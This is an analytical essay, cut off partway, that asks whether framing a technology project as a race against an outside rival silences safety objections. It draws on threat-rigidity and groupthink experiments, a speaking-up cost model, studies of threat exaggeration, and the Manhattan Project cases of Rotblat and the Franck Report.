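# Does an outside threat silence safety objections inside technology projects?

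## What the claim is and how it can be tested

Governments and companies often present a large technology project as a contest. The United States began its atomic bomb programme because it feared Germany would build a bomb first, and it sent astronauts to the Moon in competition with the Soviet Union. American politicians and AI companies now talk of a race with China. External threat framing means presenting work this way, so that delay looks dangerous, whether or not the threat is real. Safety dissent is an objection, from someone working on such a project, that part of the work may cause unintended harm. Many people suspect that the framing silences the dissent.

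Sociologists had the general idea long ago. According to *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, Simmel held that a struggle forces a group to put its energies under a central authority, and that a group at war therefore tolerates only small deviations among its members and suppresses or expels those who deviate further. In *The Functions of Social Conflict*, Coser (1956) argued that when a group is in continued struggle with outsiders, its internal conflicts tend to end in a split or in the forced withdrawal of the dissenters. He added that a rigid group that suppresses conflict loses a useful warning. Organisational researchers have a related hypothesis, threat rigidity, that a threatened organisation takes in less information and concentrates control at the top. Simmel's examples, though, were rising nations and the Catholic church's struggle with heretics, which are very different from an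 engineer's doubts about a valve.

### The claim in causal form

The claim is that invoking an outside adversary causes insiders on a technology project to voice fewer safety objections than they otherwise would, or decision-makers to listen to them less. This is hard to test, mainly because the right comparison is the same project with the same hazards and managers but no adversary, which nobody can observe. Finding an enemy and a silenced engineer in the same place is not enough, because people also keep safety worries to themselves in workplaces that have no enemy. *Making soft intelligence hard*, an interview study of health-care staff at three sites, found that some of what staff know about risks to patients may never reach a manager.

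Whether a threat is real is also a separate question from whether anyone uses it as an argument. A physicist who has fled Nazi Germany doesn't need an official to tell him that a German bomb would be a catastrophe, and an official can invoke a rival who is years behind. The difference matters when judging an insider who keeps quiet about safety to save time. If the rival is close and dangerous, the insider may have weighed things correctly. If the threat is exaggerated, the insider has kept quiet for a bad reason, but the silence looks the same from outside. In AI policy, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that security framing turns choices with several legitimate answers into "binary questions of national survival". This could be true whether or not China is close behind. The paper is about regulation, but a manager can use the same race argument on staff by saying that slowing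 down for safety only hands the lead to someone worse.

The subject of the objection may also matter. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of them. The concerns ranged from single bugs to features, whole products and the organisation's reason for existing, and the last kind was harder to resolve. One engineer reported a fault in safety software for construction cranes, and the firm investigated at once and found a data entry error. Another worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending. "It's not really a concern you can raise," that engineer said. The respondents were self-selected, so the study can't show how common either experience is, but the contrast fits Coser's view that groups can absorb conflicts that don't challenge their basic assumptions.

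Safety dissent is an objection to a danger in how a project is carried out, rather than to its purpose. A scientist who thinks that nobody should drop an atomic bomb on a city is objecting to the purpose, and it would be no surprise if a war made that objection unwelcome. The claim is more interesting, and harder to establish, for an engineer who wants the bomb built but thinks the storeroom may blow up. The two kinds of objection can overlap. An engineer who concludes that no design could be safe has in effect objected to the project itself, and in a race anyone who asks for six months' delay may sound to colleagues like someone who wants to lose.

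### What can happen to an objection

A safety concern can fail to do its work in four ways.

- **Self-censorship:** an insider has a concern and does not voice it.
- **Blocking:** the insider voices the concern, but someone keeps it from the people who could act on it.
- **Retaliation:** someone punishes the insider for voicing it.
- **Disregard:** the concern reaches the decision-makers, and they set it aside without answering it.

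One concern can meet several of these in turn. Self-censorship is the easiest to misjudge, because workers may be quiet simply because they have no worries. For this reason, *Walking the Plank*, a paper on experiments about speaking up, distinguishes actively withholding a concern from "unconcerned silence." Secrecy can also keep workers quiet without any self-censorship. Under compartmentalization, managers tell each worker only what the worker's own task requires, and a worker who doesn't know about a hazard can't withhold a concern about it.

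The definition of disregard also includes the words "without answering it" because a safety concern can be mistaken. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) make this point in *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, a study of 45 transcripts of conversations between flight crews, air traffic controllers and other staff before crashes and near misses. If a junior doctor proposes the wrong diagnosis, for example, a good listener disagrees. So a manager who hears an objection, gives reasons against it and carries on has not disregarded it, even if the manager later proves wrong. The captain of Trans World Airlines flight 514, however, did disregard a concern during an approach to landing in 1974. The first officer said, "I hate the altitude jumping around." The captain changed the subject to a discrepancy in the navigation aids, and the aircraft flew into a mountain.

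### When a person speaks up

Researchers on workplace behaviour commonly treat speaking up as a weighing of costs and benefits. As Janardhanan, Bindl and Stride (2022), in *Impact of collective affect on employee voice at onset of crisis*, summarise earlier work, employees speak when they expect that their words will make a difference, and fear of retaliation holds them back. A simple rule captures this. A person speaks when

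p × (L − D) > C

Here p is the chance that the objection changes the decision, L is the loss that a changed decision would avert, D is the loss the delay would cause, and C is what the speaker personally loses by speaking. D is inside the bracket because the delay happens only if the objection succeeds. C is outside because the speaker bears that loss either way. All four are the speaker's own estimates, so framing can change the result even if the facts about the hazard stay the same.

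The numbers below are invented and have no particular unit.

| Situation | p | L | D | C | p × (L − D) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 16 | Speaks |
| Delay looks more costly | 0.2 | 100 | 60 | 10 | 8 | Silent |
| Objection half as likely to work | 0.1 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 8 | Silent |
| Speaking costs twice as much | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 16 | Silent |
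| Delay and failure both look more costly | 0.2 | 150 | 60 | 10 | 18 | Speaks |

The insider stays silent in all three middle rows, but each row needs a different remedy. Where D has risen, people need a sound estimate of how close the rival is and how long the repair would take. Legal protection may be enough in a close case, but it has no effect if D exceeds L, because the insider then thinks a successful objection would do more harm than good. Where p has fallen, the project needs a dissent channel, meaning a recognised route to someone who has the power to act and is independent of the schedule. Reassurance about delay would not be enough, because with p at 0.1 and D at zero, the left side is exactly 10, which still does not exceed C. Where C has doubled, the speaker needs protection, such as anonymity or a law against dismissal.

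There is some evidence that p and C matter to real people. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) collects 30 notable cases of whistleblowing, the reporting of wrongdoing or danger to someone outside the normal chain of command. Doubt that anyone would act on the report was present in at least 40 percent of the cases, and fear of retaliation in at least 43 percent. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation (the range reflects cases with missing information). IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 ordinary software developers in which over half regretted the social impact of something they had built for their current employer. The researchers thought that resisting such work could be "career-limiting". All of this can happen without a foreign enemy, so a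 high C in a wartime project is weak evidence that the war produced it.

A threat can also push people towards speaking. A weapon failure does more harm in wartime than in peacetime, so L rises along with D, as in the last row of the table. With p and C fixed, a threat makes speech more likely whenever it adds more to L than to D.

One experiment on deadlines gives this possibility modest support. Park (2007), in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, asked students to imagine that they worked on a software project and knew of a serious defect. Some read that delivery was one month away, others that it was twelve. Among the 159 students in the final analysis, those who felt more urgency also felt more strongly that someone ought to report the defect (a standardised effect of 0.22) and, to a lesser extent, that the duty was their own (0.12). Urgency had no significant direct effect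 on their willingness to report and affected it only through that sense of duty. In the published version, *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, Park, Im and Keil (2008) suggest that managers might get more reports by stressing how little time remains. The experiment is weak evidence for that advice, because the students only said what they would do and had no job to lose. It also tested a deadline rather than an adversary. Lebel (2016), in *Overcoming the fear factor*, comes closer to an outside threat by studying employees who feared one, and links their speaking up to how open they thought their supervisors were.

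The rule leaves out conscience. Beri and Baker judged that at least 87 percent of their whistleblowers had some moral motive, and a person whose conscience troubles them enough may speak even when p is close to zero. One can handle this by subtracting the burden of living with silence from C, though this makes C harder to estimate. Fear is harder to include, because some of it involves no weighing. *Silenced by Fear* (Kish-Gephart 2009) argues that an intense and immediate threat can silence a person automatically, before they have deliberated. The rule also describes one person on one occasion, but colleagues watch what happens to that person. A dismissal raises C for everyone who hears of it, and an ignored memo lowers p.

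### Four tests of a case

The most direct test is whether dissent changed when the threat did. It needs a dated change in the threat, such as the end of the German bomb threate while work on the American bomb went on. The pandemic was a change of this type, and Janardhanan and colleagues surveyed 359 British employees in seven waves between March 2019 and May 2020. Speaking up to managers, measured on a scale from 1 to 5, was stable until February 2020 and fell after the first lockdown. The estimated slope was about zero before the onset and −0.11 after it. But the study had no comparison group, and lockdown also sent many people home, where they saw less of their managers. Historical cases have the same weakness, since budgets and staff also change when a war ends, and their data are usually worse.

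**Did parts of the project under different pressure behave differently?** Comparing two sites in the same month controls for events that affected the whole country. Ideally, the sites share an employer and secrecy rules, but only one is holding up the schedule. If objections fare equally badly at both, race pressure (the push to go faster because a rival may get there first) probably had little effect. However, the urgent site often does more dangerous work too, which gives its staff more to object to.

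One way to test the claim is to look at the reasons people gave for suppressing safety objections. A memo from the time in which an official refuses a safety measure because the enemy will not wait is good evidence, and much better than a recollection forty years later. It is not conclusive, because the stated reason may not be the real one. Officials may cite the enemy when they actually fear lawsuits, or write that the evidence of danger is insufficient when their only concern is the enemy.

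A test of the claim has to consider whether secrecy, rank, money, workload or prejudice would explain the silence equally well. Rank may explain the exchange on flight 514, which was between a junior officer and a captain and involved no adversary. Workload was at least part of the explanation on Swissair flight 111 in 1998, when the first officer told air traffic control that they had to land at once and the captain, busy with an emergency checklist, did not want interruptions. All 229 people on board died. Managers can resist a repair to save money whether or not there is an outside threat, and prejudice can lead people to take a warning less seriously because of who gives it or who is in danger. Secrecy is the hardest factor to sort out because an outside threat is often the reason for it. In those cases, secrecy is the means by which the threat silences people rather than a rival explanation.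 But secrecy rules also outlast the threats that justified them, and officials find other uses for them.

### Silence and famous cases

All four tests depend on records, and people who keep quiet about their worries leave few. *Making soft intelligence hard* describes worries that stay in "a hidden world of confidences and half-secrets", which the interviewers learned about only by asking. Nobody can now interview the staff of a wartime plant, and the surviving documents come mostly from people who did object. Self-censorship, perhaps the most common of the four outcomes, is therefore the least well recorded.

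The surviving cases are also a skewed sample, because people usually remember a warning when something went wrong afterwards. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, retested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed every time. Beri and Baker acknowledge the same problem in their own sample, which contains only people whose reports succeeded and leans towards the famous. Only 13 percent of these people sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute largely to the sampling, since anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become well known. Pandolfo and colleagues did better by including near misses in which nobody died and no aircraft was damaged. But they left out uneventful flights, so their transcripts cannot show how often a captain dismisses a worry and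 lands safely.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that managers across many projects set aside 1,000 warnings, and that 10 of the warnings were right. Inquiries into the 10 resulting disasters will each find an ignored warning, but they won't cover the other 990 or show whether managers who faced no outside threat ignored warnings at the same rate. A famous case can show that someone suppressed an objection, and sometimes why. Testing whether a threat made suppression more common also requires evidence about objections that managers answered and projects that faced no threat.

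## Experiments on groups under outside threat

Experiments can compare similar people doing the same task with and without a threat, which no historical case allows. Much of the experimental work goes back to the threat rigidity hypothesis, which Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) applied to individuals, groups and organisations in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. They proposed that under threat, people attend to less information and use fewer channels, and fewer people, higher up, make the decisions. In their account, both changes push the group towards the response it has practised most. The theory defines a threat as an outside event that people expect to damage their vital interests, which is broad enough for Amabile and Conti (1999) to have applied it to a company that was cutting staff.

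*Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?* (Kamphuis, 2010) illustrates both changes with an ambush in Iraq. A company command mistook a large ambush for a small hit-and-run raid and made conflicting reports fit that belief. It then sent its reaction force straight into the ambush and turned down the battalion's help because it wanted to stay in control. If a soldier had reported the ambush's true size, the commanders would probably have explained his report away, and nobody else was in charge to act on it.

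Staw and colleagues reviewed research on individuals under stress (most of it from the 1940s and 1950s), on cohesion and conformity in groups, and on organisations in crisis or decline. They ran no experiment of their own. They admitted that researchers in these fields used "threat" and "control" in slightly different senses, which left the review's conclusions more speculative than they wanted.

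Their prediction also has two conditions that people who cite the paper often forget. A group unites behind its leaders if its members blame the threat on an outside source and believe that they can win. If they blame the group's own failings, or expect to lose, support for the leaders weakens and dissent appears. If Staw and colleagues are right, members of a technology project who are confident of beating a rival should raise fewer objections than those who think they have already lost, contrary to the usual suspicion that fear of losing silences people.

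According to the original paper, rigidity can be functional. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) complain that later writers nonetheless gave it a bad name. When a danger is familiar, the practised response may be the right one, and a long discussion would waste time. Rigidity causes trouble when conditions have changed so much that past experience no longer applies, as is often the case with the hazards of a new technology.

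### Tests of the two mechanisms

Gladstein and Reilly (1985), in *Group Decision Making under Threat*, tested the theory with a management game in which groups of students ran simulated companies. Groups under threat used less information, as the theory predicts, but control did not become concentrated among fewer people.

In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) examined whether stress concentrates control within a group. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results. In some, members of a stressed group accepted more of the leader's suggestions, and members of competing groups named fewer people as leaders than members of cooperating groups did. In others, stressed groups became more egalitarian, and members asked for opinions more often. Driskell and Salas compared two predictions. If stress concentrates control, subordinates should give way more and superiors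 less, but if it simply makes people want information, both should give way more.

The experimenters recruited 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student sat alone and met his partner over closed-circuit television, though the partner was a recording. For some students the partner was Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and for the others it was Seaman Webster, whom they outranked. The student looked at 25 slides, each with two checkerboard patterns, and chose the pattern with more white in it. After seeing his partner's choice, he made a final one. The slides had no clear right answer, and the experimenters arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time. They also told some of the students that only their own final score would count for the team and that a little tear gas would enter the room during the task, though none did.

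Students who were junior to their partner kept their own choice in 57.0 percent of disagreements without the threat and 41.1 percent with it. For students who were senior to their partner, the rate fell from 73.3 to 59.5 percent. The two drops, of about 16 and 14 points, did not differ significantly (p = 0.79). The theory of concentrated control predicts that under threat subordinates will defer more and superiors will defer less, but in this experiment both groups deferred more.

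The superiors' behaviour suggests that a threatened boss may be easier to persuade, but that helps safety dissent only if subordinates voice their objections. Nobody in this experiment had to speak up, because the equipment displayed the partner's opinion automatically. A seaman's view reached his superior whether or not a real seaman would have dared to voice it. Driskell and Salas describe a flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the simulated flights crashed because the first officer failed to take control.

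The teams also had only two people, so the partner was the only other source of information. Most technology projects are large, and Driskell and Salas suggest that the leader of a large organisation might react differently, by relying on a few trusted subordinates.

Kamphuis's more basic complaint was that choosing between two patterns gives a team nothing to work out together. Business games produce real teamwork but leave the experimenter with little control. So he built a computer task in which three people planned the evacuation of a group from hostile territory. One handled intelligence, one handled logistics and one led. Each knew things the others did not, and they kept receiving messages about snipers, snow and broken-down vehicles, along with irrelevant news from home.

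The participants were 81 civilians, and the results cover 26 teams, half of them under threat. Kamphuis told the threatened teams that they were in a study of performance at high altitude, and that the oxygen in their climate chamber might fall to the level found at up to 6,000 metres. A physician warned them about vomiting, palpitations and fainting, but the oxygen level never changed. In the table, d is the difference between threatened and unthreatened teams in standard deviations.

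| Change under threat | Source of the data | d |
|---|---|---|
| Opened fewer messages with relevant but less obvious information | Computer log | 0.72 |
| Had less of an overview | Questionnaire | 1.03 |
| Leader exerted more control | Questionnaire | 1.17 |
| Leader involved the others less | Questionnaire | 0.76 |
| Deliberated less | E-mails | 1.05 |
| Coordinated less | Computer log | 0.90 |
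| Forwarded fewer messages that a teammate had missed | Computer log | 0.71 |
| Made more errors in the plan | Finished plan | 2.06 |

Both mechanisms appear here, and the damage to the plans was very large. The row on forwarded messages comes closest to safety dissent, since it records whether people told a colleague something the colleague had overlooked, but it is also one of the weaker results. Kamphuis used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Under the more common two-sided test, the results for opened messages, involvement by the leader and forwarded messages would all miss the usual 5 percent threshold. The evidence for concentrated control is stronger than the evidence for narrowed information because it includes what people wrote in their e-mails as well as what they said about their leader.

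Workload may explain why threatened superiors became more receptive in one experiment and more controlling in the other, though neither experiment tested this. Driskell and Salas's students had one opinion to consider at a time, while Kamphuis's leaders had to coordinate two people and deal with a stream of messages. If workload is the reason, a threat might discourage dissent most where leaders are already overloaded.

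Kamphuis then ran a second experiment with 174 officer cadets in 58 teams. Half of the teams took a short course on who in the team knew what and how to combine that knowledge, with an explanation of each role and a guided discussion. Among teams without the course, a threat made members less aware of one another's expertise and worse at coordinating and monitoring one another's performance. It had none of these effects on the trained teams. Kamphuis also remarks that threat does not impair actions governed by rules. That would favour safety reviews, which a project must pass before work continues, over waiting for someone to volunteer a warning.

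### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis's theory of groupthink is the best-known account of bad decisions in close groups. It holds that members want so much to agree that they stop testing the decision, put pressure on doubters and keep their own doubts to themselves. Janis based the theory on policy fiascos. Staw and colleagues pointed out that every one involved an external threat, so the threat, rather than the closeness of the group, may have caused the bad decisions.

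Experiments have given Janis's full theory only weak support. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), Turner, Pratkanis, Probasco and Leve produced poor decisions in the laboratory by combining a threat to members' self-esteem with group labels that made them feel they belonged together. Cohesion and threat each affected some of the symptoms of groupthink that members reported, but did not reinforce each other's effects on those symptoms. Decisions improved when the experimenters gave groups an excuse for a possible bad performance, which suggests that members had been protecting the group's good opinion of itself. A threat to self-esteem differs from a threat from an outside enemy, although people on a famous project may worry about both.

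*Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* comes closer to studying a real adversary. In its simulated conflict, groups disagreed about values and competed for scarce resources. Groups whose sense of threat rose sharply got worse at solving problems, whether or not they also became more cohesive. But groups that were very cohesive and becoming more so also got worse, regardless of how their sense of threat changed. The researchers compared changes over time and did not assign groups to feel threatened, so something else, such as losing the contest, could have both raised the sense of threat and worsened problem-solving.

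### How groups treat a critic

Concentrated control and narrow attention can stop an objection even when no one dislikes the objector. Psychologists have studied retaliation separately, mainly through reactions to people who criticise their own group. Groups normally treat such critics leniently. Tan (2016), in *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect*, reviews a long series of experiments in which people accept criticism of their country, university or religion more readily from a fellow member than from an outsider who makes the same criticism. The usual explanation is that people credit a fellow member with good intentions.

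Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois (2010), in *United we stand*, tested whether this tolerance survives a conflict. They gave Muslim Indonesians an extract from an interview in which the speaker criticised Muslims. Some participants believed the speaker was Muslim, and others believed he was Christian. Half had first read an article about intense conflict between Muslims and Christians in Indonesia, and the other half something neutral. Those who had read about the conflict reacted more negatively to the Muslim critic and his comments than those who had not, and they did not favour him over the Christian.

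However, the conflict article did not change how far readers agreed with the criticism or what motives they attributed to the critic. In the speaking-up rule, this looks like a rise in C, what the objector stands to lose, with no clear change in p, the chance that the objection works. The Muslim critic lost his advantage even though readers' view of his motives did not change, which is surprising if critics from inside the group normally escape backlash because people assume they mean well. An engineer who hopes her obvious commitment to the project will protect her may therefore be too optimistic if the project is in a conflict.

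There are good reasons to be cautious about this experiment. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, judge that the classic studies in this field were largely underpowered, with too few participants to detect the effects reliably. The criticism in the experiment was also aimed at a whole religious community, whereas a report that a valve leaks might offend only the valve's designer. But engineers sometimes have to criticize their whole group too, and a statement such as "we don't take safety seriously here" is much closer to what the Indonesian participants read.

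Conflict is not the only condition that makes groups less tolerant of critics. Tan lists experiments in which groups were harder on newcomers, on members who seemed weakly attached to the group and on people who criticised it in front of an outside audience. Group members also reacted more negatively to criticism when they thought fellow members would see their response. So people may respond more harshly to a colleague's safety worry in a meeting than they would in private, and a colleague who goes to a newspaper can expect an even harsher response.

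Time pressure has a similar effect even without an adversary. Kruglanski and Webster (1991) studied groups of Israeli scouts who had to choose the site of a work camp. The researchers secretly told one member of each group to hold out for an unpopular choice. The others rejected him more strongly when he announced his view close to the deadline than when he announced it earlier. In further experiments, people in a noisy room were also harder on a dissenter. Kruglanski and Webster argue that time pressure and noise both make people want a settled answer.

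This result seems to conflict with Park's experiment on software defects, in which students who felt more urgency also felt a stronger duty to report. Both could be true if a deadline makes the person who knows about a defect more anxious to mention it and everyone else less pleased to hear about it. Counting how many people speak up would then miss the change in how colleagues treat them.

### Who exaggerates the threat

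In all of these studies, the experimenters created the threat. In a real project, people usually hear about the rival from managers, who have interests of their own. Barclay and Benard (2013), in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, tested whether people with a privileged position exaggerate threats to keep that position.

Their first study had 66 participants, mostly Cornell University students, who played a game for real money in groups of three. One member of each group held the high rank and so received 80 lab dollars a round, while the other two received 50 each.

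1. The computer drew a risk, from 0 to 100 percent, that the whole group would fail. If it failed, everyone lost their earnings for that round and the one before. Nobody saw the true figure.
2. Each player could spend up to 10 lab dollars to change the figure that the computer would announce. Each dollar moved it by 5 percentage points and left the true risk as it was.
3. After seeing the announced risk, each player decided how much to put into a common fund. Every dollar in the fund cut the true risk by half a percentage point. The computer then multiplied the fund by 1.5 and shared it equally.
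4. If the group survived and the two low-ranking players had together kept more money than the high-ranking one, one of them took over the high rank.

Suppose the true risk is 40 percent and the high-ranking player spends 2 dollars to exaggerate it, so the others see 50 percent. If the group then puts 60 dollars into the fund, the true risk falls to 10 percent. Players who contribute help the group but have less money left for the contest over rank.

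On average, high-ranking players paid to raise the announced risk in all 20 rounds, and low-ranking players did so in 18. High-ranking players spent 2.5 percent of their income on this, while low-ranking players spent 0.9 percent. The exaggeration raised contributions to the fund by 0.31 percent of players' income for each extra point of risk they saw, even though everyone knew that the announced figure might be false.

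The sums are small, but they show why exaggerating the threat benefits a high-ranking player. On average, a high-ranking player spent 2 dollars, which raised the announced risk by 10 points and drew an extra 1.55 dollars from each of the other two. That player's share of the enlarged fund was 1.55 dollars, 45 cents less than they had spent. But the other two now had 3.10 dollars less between them to spend on taking the high rank, while its holder had only 2 dollars less to spend on defending it. The true risk of failure also fell by about one and a half points.

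Barclay and Benard doubt that the exaggeration was a benevolent lie, even though the group did become safer. One reason is that the players who exaggerated more tended to contribute less themselves. Their second study, with 96 new participants, supports them. High-ranking players spent 1.7 percent of their income on exaggeration when the computer assigned ranks at random, and 2.3 percent when they had to defend their rank. Low-ranking players cut their spending from 1.2 to 0.5 percent when rank was open to competition. Groups also failed more often under competition, in 24 percent of rounds instead of 15.

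The results of the third study, with 108 participants at Indiana University, are more mixed than in Barclay and Benard's summary. In one condition, which repeated the first study, high-ranking players did not exaggerate significantly more than the others (p = 0.43). They exaggerated significantly more only in a second condition, where the high-ranking player could also divide the common fund at will. The evidence for the effect of rank is therefore weaker than the evidence for the other main finding, that players of both ranks exaggerate and that exaggerating works.

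A later version of the game, with 120 people at the University of Guelph, is even more relevant because it varied only the description of the threat. All the players read that they co-owned a business. Half read that rival firms might out-compete it, and the other half that it might run out of money in an uncertain economy. Fewer than 6 percent of the words in the instructions differed, and the rules and payments were identical. Players who read about rivals put about 7 percentage points more of their income into the common fund. The gap narrowed as the announced risk rose, and was small at the highest levels. High-ranking players exaggerated more than low-ranking ones only when the danger came from rivals.

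This experiment isolates the effect of external threat framing about as well as a laboratory can, because a few words about a competitor changed what people did while the rest of their situation stayed the same. The words had the most effect when the danger was low or moderate, as it would be for a project whose rival is years behind. But the players could not talk to one another, so nobody could object. It is also unclear whether the result suggests that a threat would lead to more safety dissent or less. Paying into the fund was a personal sacrifice that made the group safer, and so is reporting a hazard to a manager who doesn't want to hear about it.

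### Members who object because they care

Packer (2008) built a theory of dissent on that second possibility. In his normative conflict model, people who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms, but they will challenge a norm they think is harming the group. Weakly attached members have less reason to object and may keep quiet or drift away. In *Avoiding Groupthink* (2009), Packer reported that strongly identified members were willing to voice dissent about problems that affected the whole group, while weakly identified members stayed silent.

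Simmel and Coser would expect an outside threat to make people more attached to their project. If it does, Packer's model implies that the threat could produce more objections. But people will object only if they believe that the hazard would hurt the project and that raising it would help the project more than avoiding conflict would. An outside threat can strengthen the first belief and weaken the second, just as it can raise both L and D in the speaking-up rule.

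Packer's model and threat rigidity conflict less than they seem to. Packer describes who is willing to dissent, while Staw and colleagues describe how the group treats a dissenter. The same threat may lead a committed engineer to speak up and make colleagues unwilling to listen.

Packer's model also suggests that it matters who would be hurt. Loyalty gives an engineer a reason to speak if she fears that a fault will destroy the project's only prototype. It gives her much less reason, and may give her a reason to stay silent, if the likely victims are people outside the project or workers whom the managers regard as replaceable. If so, an outside threat should suppress warnings about danger to outsiders more than warnings about danger to the mission. No experiment described here varied who would be hurt.

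### From an hour in the laboratory to years on a project

Kamphuis's evacuation scenario ran on a 45-minute timeline, and players in Barclay and Benard's first study earned about 14 dollars each. Some features of the laboratory give reason to expect weaker effects in a project that lasts for years, and others give reason to expect stronger ones.

The experiments may exaggerate the effect of a long race. Fear of fainting in the next half-hour is intense, while most engineers know of a foreign rival only from the news. Barclay and Benard also expect people who hear repeated false alarms to become sceptical, and staff who have heard for three years that the rival is six months away have had time to notice that the warnings were wrong. The experiments may also exaggerate deference. A student who gave way to Lieutenant Webster about a checkerboard gave up nothing, because there was no right answer,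 while an engineer who has measured a leak has much better grounds for insisting.

However, the experiments leave out most of the personal risk of speaking up. Driskell and Salas's students would never work with their partner, who could not dismiss them, block a promotion or take away a security clearance. No participant learned to stay quiet by watching a colleague suffer for objecting. A one-hour session with strangers can't reproduce the fear of retaliation that Beri and Baker found among whistleblowers. A long project also gives managers time to choose whom they consult, so control could concentrate gradually even if it doesn't during a short experiment.

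Sample size is a more serious weakness in these experiments than the choice of participants. Navy students and officer cadets aren't typical undergraduates, but in Kamphuis's two experiments untrained cadets suffered under threat much as the civilians had. With 13 teams in each condition, a difference has to be about 0.7 standard deviations to reach statistical significance, even in a one-sided test. Smaller effects would be missed, and those that reach significance are likely to be overestimates. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of work on threat rigidity and still called for research to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions, as well as studies that follow the effects over time.

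None of these experimenters mentioned AI or China, and none counted safety objections. A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could describe to AI engineers a model with a known fault and a repair that takes two months, tell half of them that a Chinese laboratory is close behind, and ask everyone what they would do. To separate the parts of the speaking-up rule, they would also ask how much harm the delay would do, whether a manager would act on the objection, and what consequences the objector would face. A group of managers could then receive the objections and decide how to respond. The test would not show what happens when the most worried engineers resign and leave the project to colleagues who were never worried.

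## Atomic scientists who objected after the German threat faded

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 that fear no longer had a basis, but the work continued. The project is therefore a natural experiment in which events, rather than a researcher, removed the threat. Objections became more common afterwards, though mostly outside the laboratory that was designing the bomb, and several other things changed in the same months.

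### When the threat faded, and for whom

Scientists on the project learned at different times that the German threat had faded. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, Allied fears of a German bomb lasted until the Alsos mission of 1944, an intelligence operation to find out how far German physicists had got. An article in the New York Review of Books recounts that the team entered Strasbourg late that year and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. Few people on the project heard about this. In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago wrote that they had been "living in constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. Secrecy seems to have prolonged their fear by about five months.

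The project's leaders may never have intended to use the bomb on Germany. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge, told President Truman in April 1945 that the target "was always expected to be Japan", according to a document in Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005). *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) cites the minutes of a May 1943 meeting at which officials already favoured a Japanese fleet as the target, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. Byers also quotes a note Groves made in March 1945 after he and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not the need to go ahead.

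### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, started work on a bomb in Liverpool in 1939, hoping to deter Hitler from using one. Early in 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the project designed its weapons. He explained in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he soon saw the enormous scale of the American effort and concluded that Germany could not match it. He stayed, unhappily, in case the Germans found a shortcut. Rotblat recalled forty years later in *Rotblat Account* that Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave.

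Rotblat's superior, the British physicist James Chadwick, took his request to leave to the head of intelligence at Los Alamos, who showed Chadwick a thick dossier. Security agents had concluded that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. The rest was easy to refute because the agents had given dates for conversations that never took place. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The agreed cover story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. A box of his research notes and letters vanished on the train to New York, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

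The dossier probably wasn't retaliation for Rotblat's request to leave, though it looks like it, because the agents seem to have compiled it before he asked. The order to keep quiet is a clearer case of blocking. If Rotblat had been free to explain why he left, a colleague who had also joined because of Germany would have learned that the German danger was over and that a person could leave. Instead, the colleague heard only that Rotblat was worried about his wife. The order may have had a genuine security reason, since the state of the German project was itself secret intelligence.

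Rotblat discussed the question with other scientists before he left and again long afterwards. The most common reason they gave for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the first test. Others believed that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. A third group agreed with Rotblat that the work should have stopped but feared that taking a stand would damage their careers.

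Only the people in that last group were censoring themselves out of fear. Those who thought of Japan had judged that stopping would do too much harm. Rotblat also believed that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work, in which case they had no moral objections to hold back. These are one man's recollections of other people's motives, and he had reason to judge them harshly. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's introduction to *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. If the race with Germany had been the main thing holding back objections at Los Alamos, more resignations would be expected once it ended.

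### The Franck Report

Scientists disagreed more openly at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had built the first nuclear reactor. On 2 June 1945 its head, Arthur Compton, told the staff about the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, says this briefing set off a flurry of activity. Nine days later a committee of seven scientists under the physicist James Franck completed a report for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson.

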